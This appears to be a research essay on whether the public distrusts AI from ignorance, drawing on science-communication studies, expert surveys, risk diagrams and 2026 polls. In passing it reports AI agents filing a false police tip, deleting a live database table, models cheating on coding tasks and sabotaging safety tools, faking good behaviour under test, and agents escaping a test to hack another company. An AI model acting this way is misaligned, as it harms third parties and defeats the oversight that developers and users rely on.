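Warnings about extinction and campaigns about jobs are both meant to bring the public closer to what some specialists believe. Such efforts often assume that the public disagrees with experts because it knows less, and would agree if it knew more. Critics of this assumption, many of them sociologists of science, call it the deficit model. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, came close to it in January 2025, when he told Parliament that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation" in British science.

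Surveys have long shown that most people know little textbook science. The critics mostly dispute that this is why people disagree with experts.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Their best-known case comes from Cumbria, in northern England, where thunderstorms dropped radioactive cesium on the hills after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with the hill farmers, who live by selling lambs in late summer and autumn. Scientists and politicians first dismissed the effects of the fallout as negligible, but on June 20 the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. The government instead extended it indefinitely, and about 150 Cumbrian farms were still restricted when Wynne wrote.

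The scientists based their predictions on alkaline clay, which binds cesium and keeps it out of plants. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, where roots can take cesium up, so it kept passing from the soil to the grass to the sheep. Officials went on advising farmers to keep their lambs, saying levels would soon fall, and farmers who took this advice missed the deadline for compensation.

The farmers in Wynne's account understood sheep, though nothing in it suggests that they understood the soil chemistry any better than the scientists did. Scientists planned to test bentonite, a mineral that binds cesium, by fencing sheep into treated plots on the hillside. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials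 also suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which was so scarce that, according to one farmer, it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

Many farmers also suspected that the cesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. For at least a year, government scientists insisted that the ratio of cesium isotopes ruled this out. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained about twice as much cesium-137 as cesium-134, while older material from Sellafield contained about ten times as much, because cesium-134 decays much faster. It later emerged that only about half the cesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

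When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the fingerprint, many talked about the secrecy surrounding the fire. This did answer the question, although the interviewers at first thought it didn't, because farmers who couldn't measure isotopes could still judge the people who did by their record.

The case is strong evidence that experts can be wrong and that lay people can know things experts need, but weaker evidence that lay views in general are sound. Farmers who thought none of the cesium came from Chernobyl were mistaken. Some farmers accused officials of having known all along how long the contamination would last, and others accused them of being too arrogant to admit they didn't know. These accusations can't both be literally true. Hill farmers are also specialists in hill farming, so their closest equivalents for AI may be nurses who work with a diagnostic tool, or detectives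 who know how much time a false tip can waste, rather than people who have never come across an AI agent.

The selection of cases is also a problem. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a skeptical Times Higher Education review of a book of local studies modeled on Wynne's, notes that the researchers interviewed people after a local environmental problem had arisen. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often suspicion of experts is justified.

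### How well knowledge predicts attitudes

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested more broadly whether people who know more about science view it more favorably, pooling 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Respondents had answered quiz questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, and said what they thought of science or particular technologies. After adjusting for age, gender and education, Allum and colleagues found an average coefficient of 0.08, meaning that someone whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have an attitude only 0.08 standard deviations more favorable. A correlation of that size would by itself account for less than 1 percent of the variation in attitudes.

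The average hides differences between subjects. Adding up the published coefficients gives these predictions:

| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |

Knowledge of biology predicts attitudes to genetically modified food better than general science knowledge does. Allum and colleagues write that this link is about as strong as the one between general science knowledge and attitudes to science in general, but by their figures it is only about half as strong.

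The link between knowledge of science and positive attitudes towards it is weak but persistent. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Short quizzes measure knowledge imprecisely, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is. Even a stronger correlation would not show that knowledge changes attitudes, since people who like science may simply learn more of it.

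Another study suggests that knowledge can even make people disagree more. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and tested their knowledge of science and skill with numbers. People who scored higher on the tests worried very slightly less (r = −0.05), though they should have worried more if ignorance were the reason for low concern.

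Kahan and colleagues then compared people with opposite worldviews. "Egalitarian communitarians", who favor equality and collective action, gave an average rating of 7.4. "Hierarchical individualists", who favor established ranks and dislike interference with individual choices, averaged 3.15. As scores on the combined test rose, concern rose slightly in the egalitarian group (r = 0.08) and fell slightly in the hierarchical one (r = −0.12). If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the gap would be roughly 1.2 points wider among people one standard deviation above the test average than among people one below. That increase is modest compared with the overall gap of more than 4 points, but under the deficit model the gap should shrink as scores rise.

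The average member of each group was an independent who leaned toward one side, so the groups are not political parties. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people gain little from an accurate belief about the climate, because one person's opinion doesn't affect it, but can lose friends by holding a belief their group rejects. They also suggest that people who reason well are better at defending their group's position. Kahan and colleagues consider this interpretation provisional and say it needs experiments.

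It would apply to AI only if people's opinions about AI came to signal which group they belong to. Conservatives and liberals in the first Engagious round supported the same six policies, so this may not have happened yet in the United States. If it does, a clear explanation of reward hacking could give each side better arguments for what it already thinks.

However, the quizzes in these studies covered textbook facts. Knowing whether electrons are smaller than atoms is very different from knowing that a fan can remove radon from a house. The results are strong evidence against using general science lessons to win people over, but we can learn little from them about correcting a specific belief that a decision depends on.

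### What AI researchers think of the public

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, surveyed 4,260 people who had recently published AI research. It reports that researchers "tend to have a 'deficit model' of the public" and want the public involved downstream, which roughly means after the main choices about what to build. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, explains in *What Do You Think About AI?* (Communications of the ACM) that these researchers attribute low trust in AI to low AI literacy.

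The survey also asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.4 percent gave answers about the public misunderstanding AI, more than the 4.5 percent who mentioned bias or the 3.4 percent who mentioned existential risk. The researchers may well be right that most people don't understand AI, but the deficit model is the further claim that this lack of understanding is why people distrust it.

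O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public mostly agreed about AI's harms, although the team had expected their views to be very different. Both groups picked the same top three from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed sharply about benefits. In a 2023 survey, 36 percent of the British public thought AI would not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of the researchers.

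The agreement on harms counts against the view that public worries come from ignorance. But people can select "cybercrime" without knowing how AI makes it easier, and the researchers who answered may not be typical of their field, since the final sample was only about 4 percent of those invited. The disagreement on benefits could reflect a lack of knowledge or a difference in who expects to gain. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 British adults run with the Alan Turing Institute, supports the second explanation. People on lower incomes were more likely to think that a technology's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, even after adjusting for other characteristics.

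In that survey, 39 percent of people overall were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57 percent of Black people and 52 percent of Asian people. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites earlier research in which such software classified white men's faces more accurately than darker-skinned women's. People who are more likely to be wrongly identified have more reason to worry, whether or not they can explain how the software works.

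Only 18 percent had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, yet 59 percent were concerned about it. This result is harder to interpret, because many of the concerned respondents must have formed their opinion while answering, perhaps from what they already thought of the benefits system.

Taking lay views seriously doesn't settle which risks should come first, either. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. But *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with 100 influential figures in AI and found that the public feared AI getting out of control, while the influential figures emphasized regulation.

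### Judging companies and governments

Wynne's farmers judged the fallout partly by judging the people in charge of it. The same reasoning applies to AI, and simple arithmetic shows why:

chance of harm = chance that the system misbehaves × chance that nobody stops it in time

Suppose someone thinks an AI agent has a 20 percent chance of doing something seriously wrong in a year, and that its developer would miss half of such cases. That implies a 10 percent chance of harm. An explanation of how the system works might persuade them that misbehavior is only half as likely, which would lower the chance of harm to 5 percent, but it wouldn't show them whether the developer is watching. If they instead kept their original view of the technology but came to believe that the developer would miss only one case in twenty, the chance of harm would fall to 1 percent.

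British answers fit this account. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 72 percent said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier, and 65 percent said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions. A slightly smaller majority, 61 percent, said so about information on how a system had reached a decision. Helen Margetts, quoted in Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, says that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it. This is a correlation, and people who like AI may be more willing to believe that someone has it under control.

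Distrust can also make people feel powerless. Respondents in *Scary Robots*, an earlier British survey, felt they had no control over how AI develops, and some cited the power of corporations or government. A lesson on machine learning would not change that belief.

Lay judgments can still be mistaken. Anthropic took seventy-two days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so someone who thinks it took an hour is wrong. Whether a company checks what its agents do is also a factual question, even if outsiders struggle to answer it. But explaining the facts cannot settle how much risk people should accept for someone else's profit, or who should have the power to decide.

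### The mental models reply

The mental models researchers also reject the deficit model. In their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff argue that blaming the public lets scientists avoid their own responsibility, and that scientists have often failed to understand the public. They write that a teacher decides which topics matter in a classroom, but the audience's decisions determine the topics in risk communication. The aim is to inform those decisions without manipulating them.

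Much of this reply succeeds. Open interviews in Cumbria would probably have revealed the shortage of valley grass before officials gave useless advice, just as the Kenyan interviews revealed that shoppers feared the chemical dip. The method also has coders record values separately from errors. Some beliefs are wrong in ways that matter. For example, a person who expects a single patch to end the trouble with AI agents is making a prediction that events can prove false.

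The critics' objection is stronger when the experts are wrong. A mental models team working in Cumbria in the summer of 1986 would have drawn its diagram with scientists who almost all agreed that the cesium came from Chernobyl. Its coders would have marked "some of this is from Sellafield" as a misconception, and the team would have written a leaflet to correct a true belief. Even a team that adds nodes to its diagram from interviews relies on specialists to decide which statements are false, and AI specialists often disagree.

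The reply also does not fully address who chooses which decision to help people with. Starting by asking audience members about their goals helps when each person faces their own choice, such as whether to test a house, but many choices about AI are collective. A welfare agency might commission a leaflet to help claimants appeal against an automated decision, and the team could write an excellent one without anyone asking whether the agency should automate the decision at all. Claimants would then be consulted only after the agency had chosen to automate, and the UCL survey suggests many AI researchers would like to limit public involvement to that stage.

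*The Limits of Science Communication?*, a letter in Issues in Science and Technology responding to Morgan and Fischhoff, objects that such intensive dialogue can't be extended to the general public or to global risks. This partly misunderstands the method, in which a team interviews a small sample and then writes for everyone. But although the people interviewed can help improve a leaflet, they have no authority to decide policy for the rest of the country.

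### Deliberative panels

A deliberative panel can give the public more say over the question itself. Organizers typically recruit a cross-section of people, brief them on several sides of an issue, and let them question specialists and talk in small groups. Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) argue that policymakers need people's perspectives and experience as well as expertise for AI to reflect what society values.

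Moreira and colleagues mention two projects of this general kind. Taiwan held a national online deliberation about deepfake policy, and another project used Polis, a system in which participants propose statements and vote on them, to collect preferences about how a chatbot should behave. They cite both as ways of gathering opinions, not of measuring how much opinions change. Polis can identify groups of people who think alike, but not whether anyone learned something and changed their mind.

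To find out, organizers would have to ask participants the same questions before and after the discussions, and add a comparison group, which the Existential Risk Observatory's tests lacked. A third group that only read the briefing could show how much of the change came from information alone, which is the effect the deficit model is about.

Even a large change in participants' views would not prove that they were wrong before, because organizers who choose the speakers and write the briefing can sway a panel, much as experts can slant a leaflet. Participants should therefore be able to call their own witnesses and add questions the organizers left out.

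## Can experts agree on a diagram of misalignment?

Researchers using the mental models method need an expert model before they can call anyone's belief a mistake. Specialists readily agreed on one for radon, but it isn't clear that AI specialists would accept any single diagram of misalignment.

The experts wouldn't have to agree about everything. Two radon experts could draw the same arrows and still give different estimates of how many people the gas kills. Disagreement about the arrows or what the nodes mean is more serious, because then the team can't tell which beliefs to correct.

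### Two early attempts

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a detailed diagram of how an AI far more intelligent than humans could cause a global disaster. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces a better AI, which produces a better one still, until the result is powerful enough to dominate the world. The core of the diagram is a fault tree, in which six conditions must all hold:

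1. Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum added decision boxes to show where people could step in. The boxes stand for having boards review risky research, supporting safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others.

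Barrett and Baum took the diagram's structure from published literature and gave no probabilities. They were also unsure of the logic in places. One branch lists four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI improves. They joined the possible failures of these measures with a gate marked "AND/OR?" because they could not tell whether one working measure would be enough or all four would have to work.

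To use invented numbers, if each measure has a 20 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16 percent. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59 percent. Two experts could agree on every probability in the branch and still reach answers that differ by a factor of more than 300, if one calculates the first chance and the other calculates the second.

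Parts of the diagram are out of date. One of its two main routes to a seed AI is a complete computer copy of a human brain, which is not how anyone built today's leading systems. The diagram also has no node for ordinary commercial training that rewards the wrong thing. The closest thing is a proposal to shape an AI's goals with reward and punishment while it is improving itself. And because the only outcome it includes is a global catastrophe, it leaves out lesser harms such as a false tip to the police. But another of its routes, an AI that is below human level in most respects but has a special talent for coding and AI research, has aged well, since AI now does a growing share of that work.

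The second attempt, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The project team read the literature, consulted experts and built a software model that can take probability estimates. Its nodes cover the possible paths to highly capable AI, how suddenly progress might come, whether training could produce a system with its own goals, and how much different kinds of safety research would help.

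This model is closer to present-day AI than Barrett and Baum's, though it appeared five months before ChatGPT, when the public had no experience with such systems. Unlike an expert model of radon, it is meant to set out what experts disagree about, so that they can find the source of a dispute. A team coding interviews could use it to recognize a position, but not to decide whether that position is correct.

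Later reviews suggest that the field still has no standard diagram. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes AI risk modeling as "still in its infancy". Published scenarios tend to cover one subject, such as cyberattacks, and rarely follow the whole chain from the source of a danger to the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, lists the structure of risk models among its open questions.

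Experts do not agree even on the last node. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that writers on "loss of control" often do not define control, and argues that people could lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Barrett and Baum assumed for their analysis that losing control to a superintelligence was not in itself a catastrophe. By contrast, a widely used survey question covers permanent and severe "disempowerment" as well as extinction. Two experts who expect the same future could therefore give different estimates of the chance of disaster.

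### The Delphi study

The largest recent attempt to bring expert opinion together is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, then answer again. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

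Each expert chose up to three of 24 risks as their top concerns for the next five years. Only 26.8 percent of experts chose the most popular risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 percent and large-scale disinformation with 22.1 percent. If every expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk, which is about half the share that chose weapons and cyberattacks.

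Misalignment appeared on the list as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge, and 125 said they did for this one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they assigned about 17 percent to catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 9 percent if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

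The survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths as catastrophic, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The averages also hide sharp differences among the experts, who disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe and were especially divided on some risks, including misalignment, because there is no historical record to consult.

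The written comments are more useful for drawing a diagram, because they show where the experts' reasoning differs. Some objected to the name of the risk. One wrote that harm comes from human values imprinted on the model, "not because AI has its own goals". Another replied that this defined goals in terms that were too human, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's live database while working through its own checklist. This expert saw the agent as pursuing a goal that conflicted with its user's. A third expected many narrow systems to cause moderate damage, and thought a single catastrophic superintelligence was less likely within five years.

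The first two experts may agree about what happens inside the company, including that training produced an agent that deletes things it shouldn't. They disagree about whether to call the cause a goal, and a team could resolve much of that dispute by labeling the node "learned behavior". Changing the label wouldn't resolve the third expert's disagreement, because it is about what will happen.

### Tools and agents

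*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers. Only about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship that funded the study.

Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply switch off a system that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and would develop a drive to preserve itself.

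| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

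The last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. The professional groups are fairly close on whether self-preservation will emerge, but far apart on whether people could switch the system off. The comparison is rough because there were so few safety researchers, but it suggests that experts disagree more about whether anyone could stop AI systems than about how the systems will behave.

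Field also asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. The question did not say whose misconception, so the answers can't be read as a list of the public's errors. They do help test whether experts could supply an answer key, and the experts in the published selection disagree too much to do so. One named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that catastrophe is impossible. A third named the belief that people can turn off AIs that behave badly, which 35 percent of the sample accepted. If a layperson said in an interview that people can turn off such AIs, whether the coder marked it correct would depend on which expert had drawn the diagram.

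Field suggests that skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Most arguments that AI could escape control rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Yet 63 percent of the experts had never heard the term or knew it only by name. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

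That is the deficit model again, applied to experts instead of the public, and the evidence for it is weak. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and the safety researchers, who know the terms and hold the strongest views, could alone account for much of the correlation.

Field's reading experiment tested the idea more directly. Participants rated nine statements, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article about preventing misuse, which served as a baseline. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Concern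 rose slightly overall, but neither the changes nor the differences between texts were statistically significant.

Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, but the experiment could equally have been too small to detect a worthwhile change. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two groups of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale.

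### A consensus among chatbots

Many people now ask chatbots what experts think. On November 6, 2026, Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, a question taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the models' answers with the researchers' answers.

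| | AI models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90 percent of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' typical answer is a reasonable summary, since it falls between the researchers' median and mean, but the narrow range of their answers is a problem. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks five chatbots and gets an answer of about 10 percent from each may mistake this for five independent confirmations. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

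The models also agreed on the cause. When Kauk offered four possibilities, they chose AI escaping human control in 88 percent of answers, ahead of competitive pressure, organizational failures and malicious use. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher risk estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models judge the risk more accurately, but Kauk's data cannot confirm it.

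A communication team that asked a chatbot to draft its expert model would have the same problem. The chatbot would probably produce a tidy diagram, and a second chatbot might well approve it, but the team would still need to show the draft to people from both of Field's clusters.

### An illustrative diagram

The small diagram below is our own illustration, and no panel of specialists has checked it. Its six uncertain factors are the training signal (what training rewards), the behavior the system learns, its test results, its deployment with access to tools such as a web browser, monitoring, and harm. The diagram also includes decisions. Voters choose the rules, and users choose what permissions to give an agent. Companies need two decision boxes, one for how to train a system and a later one for whether and how to release it. With a single box, the arrows would form a loop, because test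 results depend on training and also inform the release.

| Arrow | Observed by late 2026 | Contested forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' rules → both company choices | A European code tells companies to assess loss of control | Rules will greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe |
| Company's training choice → training signal | Companies decide what to reward | None |
| Training signal → learned behavior | A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety tools | More capable systems will acquire lasting goals of their own |
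| Learned behavior → test results | Models appeared to fake good behavior in experiments | Systems will reliably deceive the tests companies depend on |
| Test results → company's release choice | Companies test models before release | Companies will hold back a profitable system that fails |
| Company's release choice → deployment with tools; monitoring | Anthropic cut its test models' live web access | None |
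| User's permissions → deployment with tools | A user can refuse an agent access to email | None |
| Learned behavior; deployment with tools → harm | The false police tip | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Monitoring → harm | Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip | People will be unable to stop a system that hides or copies itself |

The middle column is stronger in some places than in others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as reward hacking, strategic deception and an AI's ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory.

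They rated none of the eight higher than "weakly plausible", a label that reflects the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean a low probability. Reward hacking and strategic deception both received this rating. In several studies, models seemed to deceive their developers, but the models may have been following patterns suggested by artificial prompts. The only two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. No study did well on whether its results would apply in real use.

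Uuk and colleagues covered only systems available up to mid-2025. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 fill part of that gap, because they happened on real websites, not in a simulation. They are good evidence that an agent with tools can do things nobody intended and that its developer may notice late. They are weaker evidence about the first half of the diagram, because it is still unclear whether training caused the false tip.

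The right-hand column is different because more laboratory studies may not settle it. Uuk and colleagues note that researchers cannot responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. They also decline to combine their eight ratings into an estimate of the overall risk, because no validated model specifies how the properties fit together. Barrett and Baum marked the same gap with "AND/OR?" ten years earlier.

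### When part of a diagram is enough

A partial diagram is enough to correct many beliefs. Some people think that an AI system must be conscious to do something its makers didn't want, or that a company always knows at once what its agents have done. These beliefs are wrong about things people have already observed, and a message can correct them without taking a position on extinction. It can also help a user decide whether an agent needs access to a bank account, because that choice depends mainly on the arrows from permissions and behavior to harm.

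Specialists from both of Field's clusters could probably accept those arrows, but nobody has asked them. A Delphi study could present one arrow at a time and ask experts whether a change in the first node would change the second, and what evidence would persuade them otherwise. Saeri and colleagues asked about the size of each risk, which encourages people to disagree about the whole chain at once.

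Coders would need an extra category, "contested forecast", for interviewees' statements that fall in the right-hand column, such as "it will kill us all" or "we can always pull the plug". They should not score these statements as correct or mistaken. This would help protect the team from marking a true belief as false, as coders could have done in Cumbria. It would also leave much of what people say about AI unscored, which is a drawback for a method meant to find and correct mistakes.

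The observed arrows are not enough for some decisions. Suppose voters are considering a halt to the development of more powerful systems that would halve the chance of a permanent catastrophe. The halt would remove 35 percentage points of risk for someone who puts that chance at 70 percent, but none for someone who puts it at zero. In 2023, the middle 90 percent of AI researchers' estimates ranged from zero to 70 percent, so giving voters any single "expert" number would be unfair to them.

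Leaving out the contested arrows would also bias readers. Someone who learns only about false tips and unpaid database queries will reasonably conclude that the harm is small, and will judge a halt on that basis. A message about a halt should therefore include the forecasts, say that specialists disagree about them, and give the main reason on each side. For example, one side expects people to be able to switch a system off because they will keep control of the hardware, while the other expects a capable system to foresee the attempt and prevent it.

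## What surveys show about public beliefs

Most surveys about AI measure how worried people are. Far fewer test whether people understand how AI systems go wrong.

### Concern in the autumn of 2026

Four national polls of American adults came out between September 18 and October 8, 2026, after news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69 percent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

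In the best-known result, 73 percent of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In another poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

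| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Same poll | Same | Which concerns you more? | People using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents harming it 33% |
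| Same poll | Same | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28; 2,140 adults, margin of error 2.9 points | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Same poll | Same | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | Extremely or very important, about 80% |
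| Reuters/Ipsos, in Reuters | September 17–20; 1,277 adults, margin of error 3 points | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | No, 73% |
| CBS News | Published September 18; US adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |

(The table shortens most of the questions.)

Nearly half of Quinnipiac's 73 percent were only somewhat concerned. The "new high" in the Reuters headline may not reflect a real increase. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 percent in a month, but the difference between two polls of this size has a margin of error of about 4 points. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The summer's news doesn't seem to have affected people's overall opinion of AI much.

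Other headlines went further. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll from the same month. In what appears to be the same poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, The Express Tribune, 2026), but people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

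These results weaken the argument that campaigners should begin with jobs and children because the public isn't concerned about catastrophe. They do not show that people put AI ahead of other problems, because respondents didn't rank it against war, prices or health care in any of the questions above.

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in a September 18–21 poll, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. These gaps could be an early sign that group loyalty is shaping opinions about AI, as Kahan and colleagues found with climate change. But similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that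 keeping AI under human control should be a high priority.

Americans may also be more worried than people in many other countries. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of over 10,000 people in eight countries, in which people in developed countries mostly expressed worry, while those in developing countries expressed excitement. Even within one country, concern depends on what the AI is for, so a single national figure for "concern about AI" would hide differences between uses. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's recent British survey, more people were concerned about AI that assesses welfare claims than about facial recognition in policing.

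### How the question changes the answer

In the Quinnipiac poll, only 33 percent of respondents were more concerned about autonomous agents than about people using AI to do harm, yet most people in the CBS News poll worried about AI models acting on their own. These results are compatible because Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two dangers, while CBS News respondents could worry about both. Quinnipiac's options also barely cover accidents, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

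Support for slowing down AI development varies with the answers a poll offers. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down, a total of 77 percent. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. Fifty-five percent said good, 13 percent said bad, and about a third took neither side. Some of that third would probably have picked "slow down" from a list like Quinnipiac's.

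Pollsters can also change the result by giving people a way to avoid taking a position. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026. The table below compares the answers, published in Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), with AP-NORC's, using the answer wording from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

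| Answer | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly / too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly / too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Not reported |

The share who think AI is moving too fast is almost identical in the two polls. The other two answers total 14 points more in the AP-NORC poll, close to the 16 percent who told Pew they weren't sure. People without a settled view may choose "about right" when they have no better option. Some opinions may also have changed in the seven months between the polls, but a campaigner who describes the 27 percent as satisfied with the pace is probably including people who aren't sure.

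Even one pollster's results can change within weeks. In a poll of May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly, so the overall figure must have been below 71 percent. Three weeks earlier, 71 percent of all respondents had said so when asked a similar question.

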